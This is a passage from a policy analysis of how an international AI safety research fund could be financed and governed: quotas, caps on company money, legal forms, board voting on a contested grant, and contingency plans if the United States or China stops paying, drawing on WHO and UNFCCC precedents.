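The quota has no effect when a country's researchers would win their guaranteed share on merit. Suppose, however, that the fund awards 220 grants of $500,000 each and German teams win only 12 on merit. Germany pays 11.5 percent of the budget, so the rule entitles it to at least $10.1 million, or 21 grants. The fund would have to reject nine better proposals from elsewhere to make up the difference. Those nine grants are only 4 percent of the programme, but the total would be higher if several countries fell short at once.

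Fair contribution also suits grants badly. If British teams won a fifth of the grant money, or $22 million, Britain would owe $12 million more towards grants than its GDP share requires. Its treasury would learn the size of the bill only after the scientists had ranked the proposals, and it might prefer British teams to lose because their wins would raise the bill.

Open competition is simpler. The European Research Council has awarded EU money on scientific merit for nearly two decades without national quotas, although researchers in a few rich countries win most of it. The Alignment Project also took applications from anywhere. A reasonable concession for the example fund would be to award $99 million purely on merit and reserve $11 million for good proposals from members whose researchers had won little. Reserved grants should still have to meet the reviewers' quality threshold. Kenya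 would benefit far more from this than from a quota, which would give it 0.3 percent of the grants, or about $350,000 a year. That is less than the average Alignment Project grant.

### Rules for company money

AI companies have money, computing power and expertise that a safety fund needs, but they have a stake in its findings. Adan and colleagues would admit them to the Network only as non-voting observers. Companies could join working groups where their expertise is most useful, but should probably stay out of a group that sets the Network's priorities.

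A fund that accepts company money also needs to limit it. If companies may provide at most a fraction *c* of total income, and governments give *G*, companies can give at most *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) × *G*. With a limit of 20 percent and $160 million from governments, companies could give $40 million. If governments paid only $120 million, companies could give only $30 million, and the fund would have to turn away $10 million just when it was short. Applying the limit to a whole replenishment round would therefore be better than applying it to each year.

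A separate limit of 5 percent per company would keep any single gift below $10 million a year, so the fund could survive losing it. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, roughly four times the share this limit would allow. Donated computing should count towards both limits at its market price.

Companies should not score proposals or sit on the panel that chooses which ones to fund, although the Alignment Project let its funders score proposals. If the panel needs a company's engineers to explain how a model works, it can ask them in writing and publish the answers. The fund should also publish the value and conditions of every gift, and make reviewers and grantees declare their ties to companies.

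Keeping a company's money away from the testing of its own models is harder. The fund could put company gifts into a separate account for fellowships and shared computing, and use only public money for grants that examine a donor's products. This helps, but a gift for computing frees public money that would otherwise have been spent on it, so the company still has some leverage over the whole budget. Asking companies to pay three years of contributions upfront would reduce that leverage, because they could not threaten to stop funding halfway through an awkward study.

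Donated cloud computing can also compromise confidentiality, because researchers who test a model on its maker's servers may reveal to the company what they are looking for. They often cannot avoid this when a company offers its model only as an online service, but for other models the fund can rent computers from another provider.

### Four legal forms

The founders also have to decide what kind of legal body will hold the money. Their choice affects how soon the fund can start and whether a company can sue it over an unwelcome finding.

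| Legal form | Time to set up | Legal immunity | Private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Several years | Strong, if the treaty provides it | If the treaty allows it |
| Trustee account | About a year | The trustee's own | If the trustee and board agree |
| National agency with partners | Months | Only what the host state has | Under the host country's rules |
| Independent foundation | Months | None at first; the host country may grant it later | Easy to accept |

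A treaty body is the slowest option to set up. Ten countries signed ESA's convention in 1975, and it came into force in 1980. One of its annexes covers privileges and immunities, according to the contents list ESA published. Immunity can stop a court from seizing the fund's money or making it name its reviewers. It would not protect a university that did the research, so the fund might have to help pay for grantees' legal defence.

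A trustee account can open sooner. Climate Funds Update's *Global Environment Facility (GEF)* dates the proposal for the GEF to 1991 and its first operations to 1992. A history published by the World Bank dates the pilot to 1990 and the permanent fund to March 1994, after long negotiations to restructure it. The Pandemic Fund also took about a year to make its first grants. The World Bank's immunities protect such an account, though the US Supreme Court narrowed them in 2019 by allowing some lawsuits over commercial activities. Using the World Bank as trustee also exposes the fund to the bank's politics, since the United States is its largest shareholder. The GEF's rules let the bank resign as trustee.

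A national agency can accept gifts from companies, as Britain's did, but the host government has the most say and may want to protect its country's companies. Other members might wonder how freely a British agency would choose grants to study Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

Setting up the fund as an independent foundation would prevent any one government from controlling it. The Global Fund began as a Swiss foundation in January 2002 and approved its first grants that April. Switzerland granted it legal immunities nearly three years later. An AI safety fund could follow the same route, but it should negotiate immunities with its host country before publishing anything that might provoke a lawsuit. It would also need strict rules on gifts because it could accept them easily.

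### When a large payer objects to a grant

Suppose the example fund's reviewers choose a $1.5 million project in which Dutch and Canadian universities would test how easily users can get leading American models to help with cyberattacks. The United States, which pays 22 percent of the budget, objects that the study is unfair to its companies and could help criminals. Japan, South Korea and Australia support the objection, but the other eight countries want to fund the project.

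If the board must approve each grant, the result depends on the voting rule. The last row of the table assumes a board like the Global Fund's, with the six largest payers in one group and the six others in a second, together with three representatives of researchers and civil society who support the grant.

| Rule | Needed to approve | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All 12 countries | 8 | Rejected |
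| One country, one vote | 7 countries | 8 | Approved |
| Votes weighted by payment | More than 50% of the money | 59.8% | Approved |
| Double majority | 8 countries and 60% of the money | 8 countries and 59.8% | Rejected |
| Two groups | Two-thirds of each group | 4 of 6 and 7 of 9 | Approved |

The double majority falls short by 0.2 percentage points. The weighted vote succeeds only because China supports a study of American models, and that result would be unlikely to persuade Washington that the fund was neutral.

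The fund could bar countries from voting on studies of their own companies. The other eleven would then approve the grant under the double majority, with eight countries and 77 percent of the remaining money in favor. But the United States and China build most of the leading models, so they would lose their vote most often, and neither is likely to accept that.

It would be better to let the reviewers' decision stand unless a double majority of the board voted to overturn it. The objectors have four countries and 40 percent of the money, well short of the eight countries and 60 percent they would need, so the project would go ahead. The same voting rule produces the opposite result because the objectors now have to find the votes.

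The GEF's procedure is close to this, but it has a clause that the example fund should not copy. The head of the GEF's secretariat normally endorses projects, but four council members can send a project to the full council if they think it breaks the GEF's rules. The project can then proceed only if the council finds that it complies. Four members are an eighth of the GEF's council but a third of the example fund's board, so the United States and its three supporters could use the clause to force a vote and win it.

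Governments could still try to influence grants by choosing compliant reviewers or pressuring the head of the secretariat. The GEF's head serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the council can remove them only for cause. The example fund should protect its chief reviewer in the same way, and could ask national science academies to nominate the rest of the panel.

Part of the American objection may be legitimate, since a published method for getting around a model's safeguards could help criminals. The fund can give the companies 90 days to fix any weakness before the researchers publish, and the researchers can leave out details that would mainly help an attacker. Neither step requires the researchers to change their conclusions.

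If the United States still objects, it may ask the fund not to spend American money on the project. The board should refuse, even at some risk of losing the American contribution of $44 million a year. The other payers could easily cover the American share of the grant, which is $330,000, but China would ask for the same treatment the next time researchers studied a Chinese model, and before long each payer would have a list of subjects it refused to fund.

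## Keeping the fund running if the United States or China abstains

The example fund would lose $44 million a year if the United States left over such a grant, and $88 million if China left too. If contributions were based on compute, losing both countries would remove nine-tenths of the budget. The other payers cannot stop either country from abstaining, but they can decide in advance how much of the gap to cover and how much to shrink the fund. The World Health Organization (WHO) had to make these decisions quickly in 2025. It shrank, and its remaining members paid more.

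### Four kinds of abstention

A country that never joins does the least financial damage, because the founders can leave its contribution out of the budget from the start. Its absence causes a shortfall only if they budget for that contribution anyway.

Joining without paying is worse for the fund than abstaining, because the fund plans around money that does not arrive and the member keeps its vote for a while. At the WHO, members can suspend a country's vote once it owes two full years of dues, according to the legal website Just Security. The United States paid nothing for 2024 or 2025, yet Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that it will lose its vote only in May 2027, if the debt is still unpaid.

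A member that leaves midway hurts the researchers who already have grants. Suppose the example fund awards $110 million in three-year grants every year, pays them in equal annual instalments and relies on future dues for the later instalments. At the end of a normal year, it still owes $73 million on that year's grants and $37 million on the previous year's. Under the exit rule suggested earlier, a member with a 22 percent share would owe $24 million of that, but the fund would have trouble collecting it. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country met its obligations for the current fiscal year in full. The United States declared its exit complete in January 2026 without paying, and the WHO still treats it as a member.

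A country may also pay only for projects it chooses. The fund gets some money and perhaps some goodwill, but the country contributes nothing to other costs, including the secretariat. This is tolerable as long as the country has no vote on the rest of the budget.

### What the United States might do

The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) contains President Trump's order of 7 January 2026 to leave 66 international bodies, 35 of them outside the UN. Many deal with climate or human rights, but the list also includes a technical body, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, and a research body, the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research. It also includes the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, whose subject is fairly close to AI safety. According to the order, the review of other organisations was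 still going on.

The Network was not on the list. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had hosted the other members in San Diego a month earlier. Its parent agency, NIST, gave reasons for taking part that include promoting innovation and countering authoritarian influence (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). The Network charges no dues and China is not in it, so American membership is weak evidence of whether Washington would pay $44 million a year into a fund that had China on its board.

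In global health, the US administration now prefers deals it controls. Health Policy Watch counts about 15 bilateral agreements, mostly with African countries and worth an estimated $16 billion, since the United States left the WHO and closed its aid agency. The most likely American contribution to an AI safety fund is therefore money for particular projects, at least until the next president takes office in January 2029. Research projects on cyberattacks or biological weapons would be the obvious candidates.

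The Congress that meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses, could write a contribution to the fund into a spending bill or give an American agency money for joint research. But the president could veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Congress cannot make the president sign an international agreement, and the money it approves may still go unspent, as happened with some UN dues in 2025. In the WHO case, the administration also ignored a condition that Congress itself had written. A research budget for a domestic agency would probably be safer than dues, because American universities would notice if the money stopped.

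### China pays its dues and gives little more

Liu reports in *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* that China became the WHO's largest assessed contributor for the first time in 2026. Its annual dues rose from $87.6 million to $137.8 million. A little over half of the increase came from the UN's new scale of assessments, and the rest came from a 20 percent rise in all members' dues. Beijing resisted the 20 percent rise, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

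China's voluntary gifts have not grown nearly as much. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, considers China unlikely to fill the gaps the United States has left, because China supports the WHO mainly through dues. In May 2025 China promised the WHO $500 million over five years, but a spokesperson for its diplomatic mission said the sum included mandatory dues as well as donations and support for other projects, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Five years of dues at the 2026 rate would come to $689 million, so if the pledge includes all of them, it is less than China already owes. It may include only the increase in dues, which would make up about half of the pledge.

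*美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026) reported that, seventeen months after Beijing announced its $500 million pledge to the WHO, there was still no record of specific payments. The outlet is Taiwanese and has little reason to favor Beijing. Payments could also be hard to identify if they were mostly ordinary dues.

China's contributions to the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) follow the same pattern. Its share of the core budget rose from 15 to 20 percent for 2026 and 2027. But in the first eight months of 2026, China gave $303,000 to the separate account for voluntary contributions, less than a third of what Ireland gave, according to UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026). China has sometimes given more in an emergency. When President Trump stopped American payments to the WHO in April 2020, China added $30 million to an earlier gift of $20 million, according to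 Think Global Health.

The choice between dues and voluntary contributions therefore affects which of the two powers is likely to pay. China would probably pay dues if it joined, though perhaps as late as October, but it might join a voluntary fund and give almost nothing. The United States has recently been more willing to make a large voluntary pledge, such as the $4.6 billion it promised the Global Fund, than to pay dues on time. A fund that wants money from both may have to charge China dues under a formula and ask the United States to fund specific projects voluntarily, an arrangement that would be awkward to explain to the other ten members.

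### What the WHO did without American money

The American share of the WHO's dues was 22 percent. In WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), the secretariat proposed leaving that share uncollected and adopting a smaller budget, which it called the "78% model". No other member's percentage changed because of the American exit.

If the WHO had divided the missing share among the other members instead, Germany's dues for 2026 would have been about $50 million rather than $39 million. China's would have been $177 million, almost 26 percent of the total and above the 22 percent ceiling. The secretariat did not suggest this to China, presumably because China was already objecting to a smaller increase.

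Members still approved the 20 percent increase in dues in May 2025, the second step in a plan they had agreed to in 2022 for other reasons. On the secretariat's draft figures, the remaining members' dues for 2026 come to $537 million, compared with $574 million from all members, including the United States, in 2025. The increase replaced about 70 percent of the lost American dues, and China supplied more than half of the increase.

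The WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, but American dues for those two years would have been only about $300 million. Most of the shortfall must have been voluntary contributions from the United States and from other governments that were cutting aid at the same time. A fund that loses a large member should expect to lose that member's voluntary contributions as well as its dues.

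*WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that 2,507 people had left the WHO's staff by 13 March 2026, and that the WHO had abolished about half of their posts. Even the reduced budget was $420 million short. When members approved the budget, Health Policy Watch reported that it cut funding for the Geneva headquarters by nearly a quarter and for the regional offices by 14 percent.

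The WHO also stopped leading some clinical trials, including trials on tuberculosis and newborn health, but kept its role in setting standards for trials. Those priorities are reasonable for a health agency, but a research fund cannot cut research in the same way because research is most of what it pays for.

Earmarking made the adjustment harder. In 2025 the WHO used $2.5 billion of voluntary money for its programme budget, but only 8 percent of that was fully flexible or restricted only by theme, according to Think Global Health. Managers could not move the rest to work the American exit had left unfunded. The example fund would have the same problem if its donors had chosen the subjects of most of its grants.

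The cuts eventually stopped, or at least paused. In September 2026 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied that the organisation was in crisis and ruled out a new wave of cuts, according to РИА Новости's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). The head of an organisation that is asking for money can be expected to sound confident, but the WHO has clearly survived. Its remaining members were still responsible for 78 percent of its dues, a much better starting point than the ten smaller payers would have under most of the formulas for the example fund.

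### When a private donor covers a country's dues

The UN climate secretariat also lost American support, but Bloomberg Philanthropies promised in *UN Special Envoy Michael R. Bloomberg Announces Effort to Ensure U.S. Honors* that it and other American funders would meet the country's obligations to the secretariat. The core budget for 2026 and 2027 is €81.5 million, according to ThePrint, and the American share is 22 percent, or about €9 million a year. In November 2025 the head of the secretariat, Simon Stiell, announced that the charity would fill the gap in the core budget, which Table.Media's *UNFCCC budget* (2025) attributes partly to other countries' late payments.

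UNFCCC's *Budget performance for the biennium 2024–2025 as at 31 December 2025* (2026) shows that the secretariat spent almost exactly what it had planned from its core budget in 2024 and 2025, so the core work seems to have continued. But one charity cannot cover every late payment. UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026) shows that 148 parties had not paid in full for the year by mid-May. The secretariat was still waiting for €24.3 million of the €41.1 million due, more than two and a half times the American share.

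In the example fund, a foundation could easily cover the American share of the secretariat, which is $2.2 million a year. The full American share of $44 million would be harder to replace. AI companies could afford it, but the limits proposed earlier (20 percent of income from all companies and 5 percent from any one) would cap their contributions at $39 million if the other governments gave $156 million. A study of an American model would then depend on money from American AI companies instead of the American government, which probably would not make the fund more independent.

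Foundations are better suited to covering a shortfall temporarily. A three-year commitment would give the governments time to adjust their budgets, and the foundation could reduce its payment each year to keep them from relying on it.

### Recalculating the bills

Let *s* be a member's original share of the budget and *m* the combined share of the absent payers. The remaining shares add up to 1 − *m*. Dividing each of them by 1 − *m* makes them add up to 1 again:

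new share = *s* ÷ (1 − *m*)

Every remaining bill therefore grows by the same factor, 1 ÷ (1 − *m*), where *m* is the missing share of the budget. This factor rises faster as *m* increases. If 22 percent of the budget is missing, the other bills rise by 28 percent. At 44 percent, they rise by 79 percent, and at 90 percent, they are ten times as large.

The alternative is to keep the bills unchanged and cut the original budget, *B*, to (1 − *m*) × *B*. The table gives both results for the example fund. "The ten" are the payers other than the United States and China.

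| Formula | Absent | Share missing | Bills multiply by | The ten pay, before → after ($ million) | Budget if nobody pays more ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | United States | 40.3% | 1.68 | 66 → 111 | 119 |
| GDP | China | 26.6% | 1.36 | 66 → 90 | 147 |
| GDP | Both | 67.0% | 3.03 | 66 → 200 | 66 |
| GDP with 22% ceiling | United States | 22.0% | 1.28 | 112 → 144 | 156 |
| GDP with 22% ceiling | China | 22.0% | 1.28 | 112 → 144 | 156 |
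| GDP with 22% ceiling | Both | 44.0% | 1.79 | 112 → 200 | 112 |
| Compute | United States | 79.1% | 4.79 | 20 → 95 | 42 |
| Compute | China | 11.0% | 1.12 | 20 → 22 | 178 |
| Compute | Both | 90.1% | 10.11 | 20 → 200 | 20 |
| 70% GDP, 30% compute | United States | 52.0% | 2.08 | 52 → 109 | 96 |
| 70% GDP, 30% compute | China | 21.9% | 1.28 | 52 → 67 | 156 |
| 70% GDP, 30% compute | Both | 73.9% | 3.83 | 52 → 200 | 52 |

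(The compute figures rest on the earlier guess that the ten hold 9 percent of the world's compute.)

If both countries abstain, the ten would have to either pay ten times as much under the compute formula or run a $20 million fund. After paying for its $10 million secretariat, the smaller fund would have $10 million left for research, less than the Alignment Project awarded in one funding call. The founders would then have to cut the secretariat as well or abandon the fund.

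The formula also raises the bill of whichever large country stays. If only the United States is absent, China would owe $89 million under plain GDP and $105 million under compute, compared with $53 million and $22 million when everyone pays, and would presumably leave too. Under the 22 percent ceiling, redistributing the absent country's share raises the remaining large payer's share to 28 percent, so the fund would need to apply the ceiling again. That country would then stay at $44 million, and the other ten would pay $156 million instead of $144 million.

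The table's figures for the blended formula come from dividing the original shares by 1 − *m*. Recalculating the GDP and compute parts separately before blending them gives a slightly different answer. With the United States absent, China would owe $94 million instead of $91 million. The founding agreement should specify one method so that members don't have to negotiate it just after a large member has left.

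If the United States and China both abstain and the other ten cover everything, all four formulas give the same bills, because the ten's compute figures follow their GDP. Germany would owe $41 million a year, Japan and Britain about $32 million each, Canada $18.6 million and Kenya $1.1 million. Parliaments are very unlikely to approve this at short notice. Even a 20 percent increase, like the one at the WHO, would raise the ten's capped contributions to only $134 million, so the fund would have to shrink.

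### Limiting the damage in advance

A low ceiling reduces the extra money the ten must find after a departure, but only because they pay part of it beforehand. With a ceiling of 15 percent, the United States and China would pay $30 million each and the ten would pay $140 million. If both countries then left, the ten would have to find another $60 million, compared with $88 million under a 22 percent ceiling, but they would already have been paying $28 million more every year. The lower ceiling is therefore a form of insurance, which is expensive if neither country ever leaves. The fund would also have to suspend the ceiling to collect $200 million if both left, because Germany alone would account for over 20 percent of the remaining members' GDP.

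A minimum number of payers protects governments from being the only ones to commit, but the threshold must be reachable without the United States and China. Requiring six countries that together owe 60 percent of the dues would work if either of the two had agreed to join. Under the capped formula, however, the other ten countries owe only 56 percent, so the fund could never open if both stayed out. A fixed sum avoids this, for example six governments and $50 million a year in signed agreements. Thresholds also let the last country needed bargain for special terms, so the founders should set a date after which they will open a smaller grant call with whoever has signed.

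A cash reserve would give the fund time to adjust if a major contributor abstained. Replacing the American share for one year would take $44 million, or 40 percent of the annual grant budget. If the fund saved $10 million a year, it would need more than four years to collect that much, and a new fund is most fragile before then. The ten founders could shorten the wait by paying a quarter extra in the first year, which would raise $28 million.

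A safety fund should refill its reserve from a fixed percentage of all income, because a reserve that depends on voluntary gifts runs low when other funding does. The WHO's contingency fund for the first days of an outbreak serves a different purpose but has had this problem. Its target is $100 million, but donors' support for it fell by more than 30 percent in 2025, and Sassmannshausen reports that less than $20 million was left in May 2026, during a serious Ebola outbreak.

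A rule that the fund can commit only money it has already received protects existing grants better than any exit clause. WHO had to cut its forecast of dues for 2024 and 2025 from $1,148 million to $887 million after deciding that the United States was unlikely to pay, and it warned that it had already made some of that money available for its programmes. If the example fund followed this rule and both large payers left, only new awards would shrink. They would fall from $110 million to about $59 million a year under the capped formula, assuming the fund kept its whole secretariat and cut grants and computing in proportion. The drawbacks are a slower start and idle money, which finance ministries dislike.

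Matching pledges can raise extra money after a departure if donors promise to give more when others do, the reverse of the GEF's old hold-back clauses. The example fund could ask each of the ten to promise up to a quarter more on this condition, which would add $28 million. If a foundation then gave one dollar for every two of that extra money, the fund would have $154 million a year without the United States or China. However, each treasury would have to plan for a payment it might never make, and some would refuse to promise it for more than one round.

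If the United States or China stays out of the fund, it could keep in contact at lower cost as an associate member. It would pay 22 percent of the secretariat's costs alone, or $2.2 million a year, and in return could attend scientific meetings and help draft research questions. It would have no vote on grants, and its researchers could not draw on the common pool. Without those limits, Germany would ask why it was paying ten times as much for nearly the same thing. The fund could also lose its American contacts if it admitted China as an associate, because the United States takes part in the Network partly to counter authoritarian influence.

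Inactive membership would also suit a country that leaves and later wants to return. When seven Soviet-bloc states tried to quit the WHO in 1949 and 1950, the organisation listed them as inactive members, and a few years later let them return for a fraction of their unpaid dues. Other members may resent such a discount, but demanding several years of arrears would probably deter a new American administration from rejoining.

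Parallel funds go further, because the absent country never sends money abroad. Suppose the ten run a pooled fund, and an American agency runs its own programme with the same research questions and a shared review panel. A joint project has one team on each side, and each funder pays its own team $1 million. If the United States cancels its programme, the other team still has its $1 million and can finish its part. China could run a similar programme without sitting on a board with the United States.

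The arrangement has the faults of any virtual common pot. It also gives the fund no control over what the American programme pays for, and an American agency might decline to study American companies. But it fits what the US government has been willing to do elsewhere, and Congress can fund a domestic agency more easily than a foreign account. If the founders can secure only one arrangement with the United States in the next two years, this is probably the most realistic option.

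### What money cannot replace

Bloomberg Philanthropies offered to meet the United States' climate reporting obligations as well as cover its payments. Private researchers can estimate a country's emissions from public data, but they cannot order an AI company to hand over an unreleased model. A fund can't do so either if the company's home country is not a member.

An American abstention would affect access to models more than a Chinese one. Researchers in other countries can study Chinese models with published weights without permission, but they need the developer's consent to examine the internals of most of the leading American models. Several American companies signed the Paris declaration although their government did not, so a fund could try to negotiate access with them directly. It should do this while relations are good and make each agreement last as long as the grants that depend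 on it, although a company under pressure from the US government might still withdraw.

Chips are easier to obtain, at least for a fund of this size, which can rent $80 million of computing a year inside member countries. But American companies own much of that capacity, so the US government might be able to restrict it. A sensible precaution would be to run some of the fund's work on members' national supercomputers, even if that costs more or means longer waits.

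Researchers can take part without their governments, as the American winners of Alignment Project grants did. Chinese scientists might find this harder if Beijing disapproved of the fund, and some members would worry about security. Leaving out all American and Chinese researchers would harm the work more than losing $88 million, because the fund could not find enough equally experienced people in the other ten countries.

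The findings also have to reach the people who build the models, most of whom work for American and Chinese companies. Publishing everything helps, but a developer is more likely to adopt a safeguard that its own government has tested and recommends. This is a good reason for the fund to keep some technical contact with both governments even when neither pays.

### Does planning for abstention encourage it?

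One serious objection is that if the other members promise to cover the shortfall, it becomes easier for the United States or China to leave. The free-rider model can be used to identify when this objection applies.

With *b* again standing for a country's benefit from each dollar of research, let *C* be its contribution and *f* the fraction of that contribution that others replace if it leaves. By leaving, the country saves *C* and loses *b* × (1 − *f*) × *C* in research. It has a selfish reason to stay only if

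*b* × (1 − *f*) > 1

At the earlier figure of 25 cents per dollar, a country saves $44 million by leaving and loses at most $11 million in research benefits, so it would leave even if nobody filled the gap. For a country with a great deal at stake, the decision can depend on whether others replace its money. If *b* is 1.2 and nobody replaces the money, leaving would save the country $44 million but cost it $53 million in research benefits, so it would stay. If others replaced a quarter of the money, the loss would fall to $40 million and the country would leave.

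The WHO is some evidence against the idea that governments will stay in a fund because leaving would badly damage it. The United States left even though the WHO had no plan for losing its largest donor and the damage was easy to foresee. A fund's fragility would probably not stop a government that had decided to leave for domestic political reasons, though it might influence one that was undecided.

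The penalty already suggested for unpaid dues, losing grants and computing time, could also deter a country from leaving. But for the country that gets 25 cents of benefit per dollar, the grants and computing time would have to be worth at least $33 million a year if nobody replaced its contribution, and $38.5 million if others replaced half. American teams might well win that much in an open competition. Excluding them would make the threat credible but remove some of the best researchers from the programme. A milder rule would let them join projects led by a member country's university but not lead their own.

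The ten should promise to replace only part of the lost money, and only for a limited time. If they agreed to cover a quarter of it for two years and let the fund shrink by the rest, they would together have to find $11 million a year after an American exit, or $22 million a year if China left too. Researchers would have time to finish their projects, and the departing government would still have to explain why there was less safety research.
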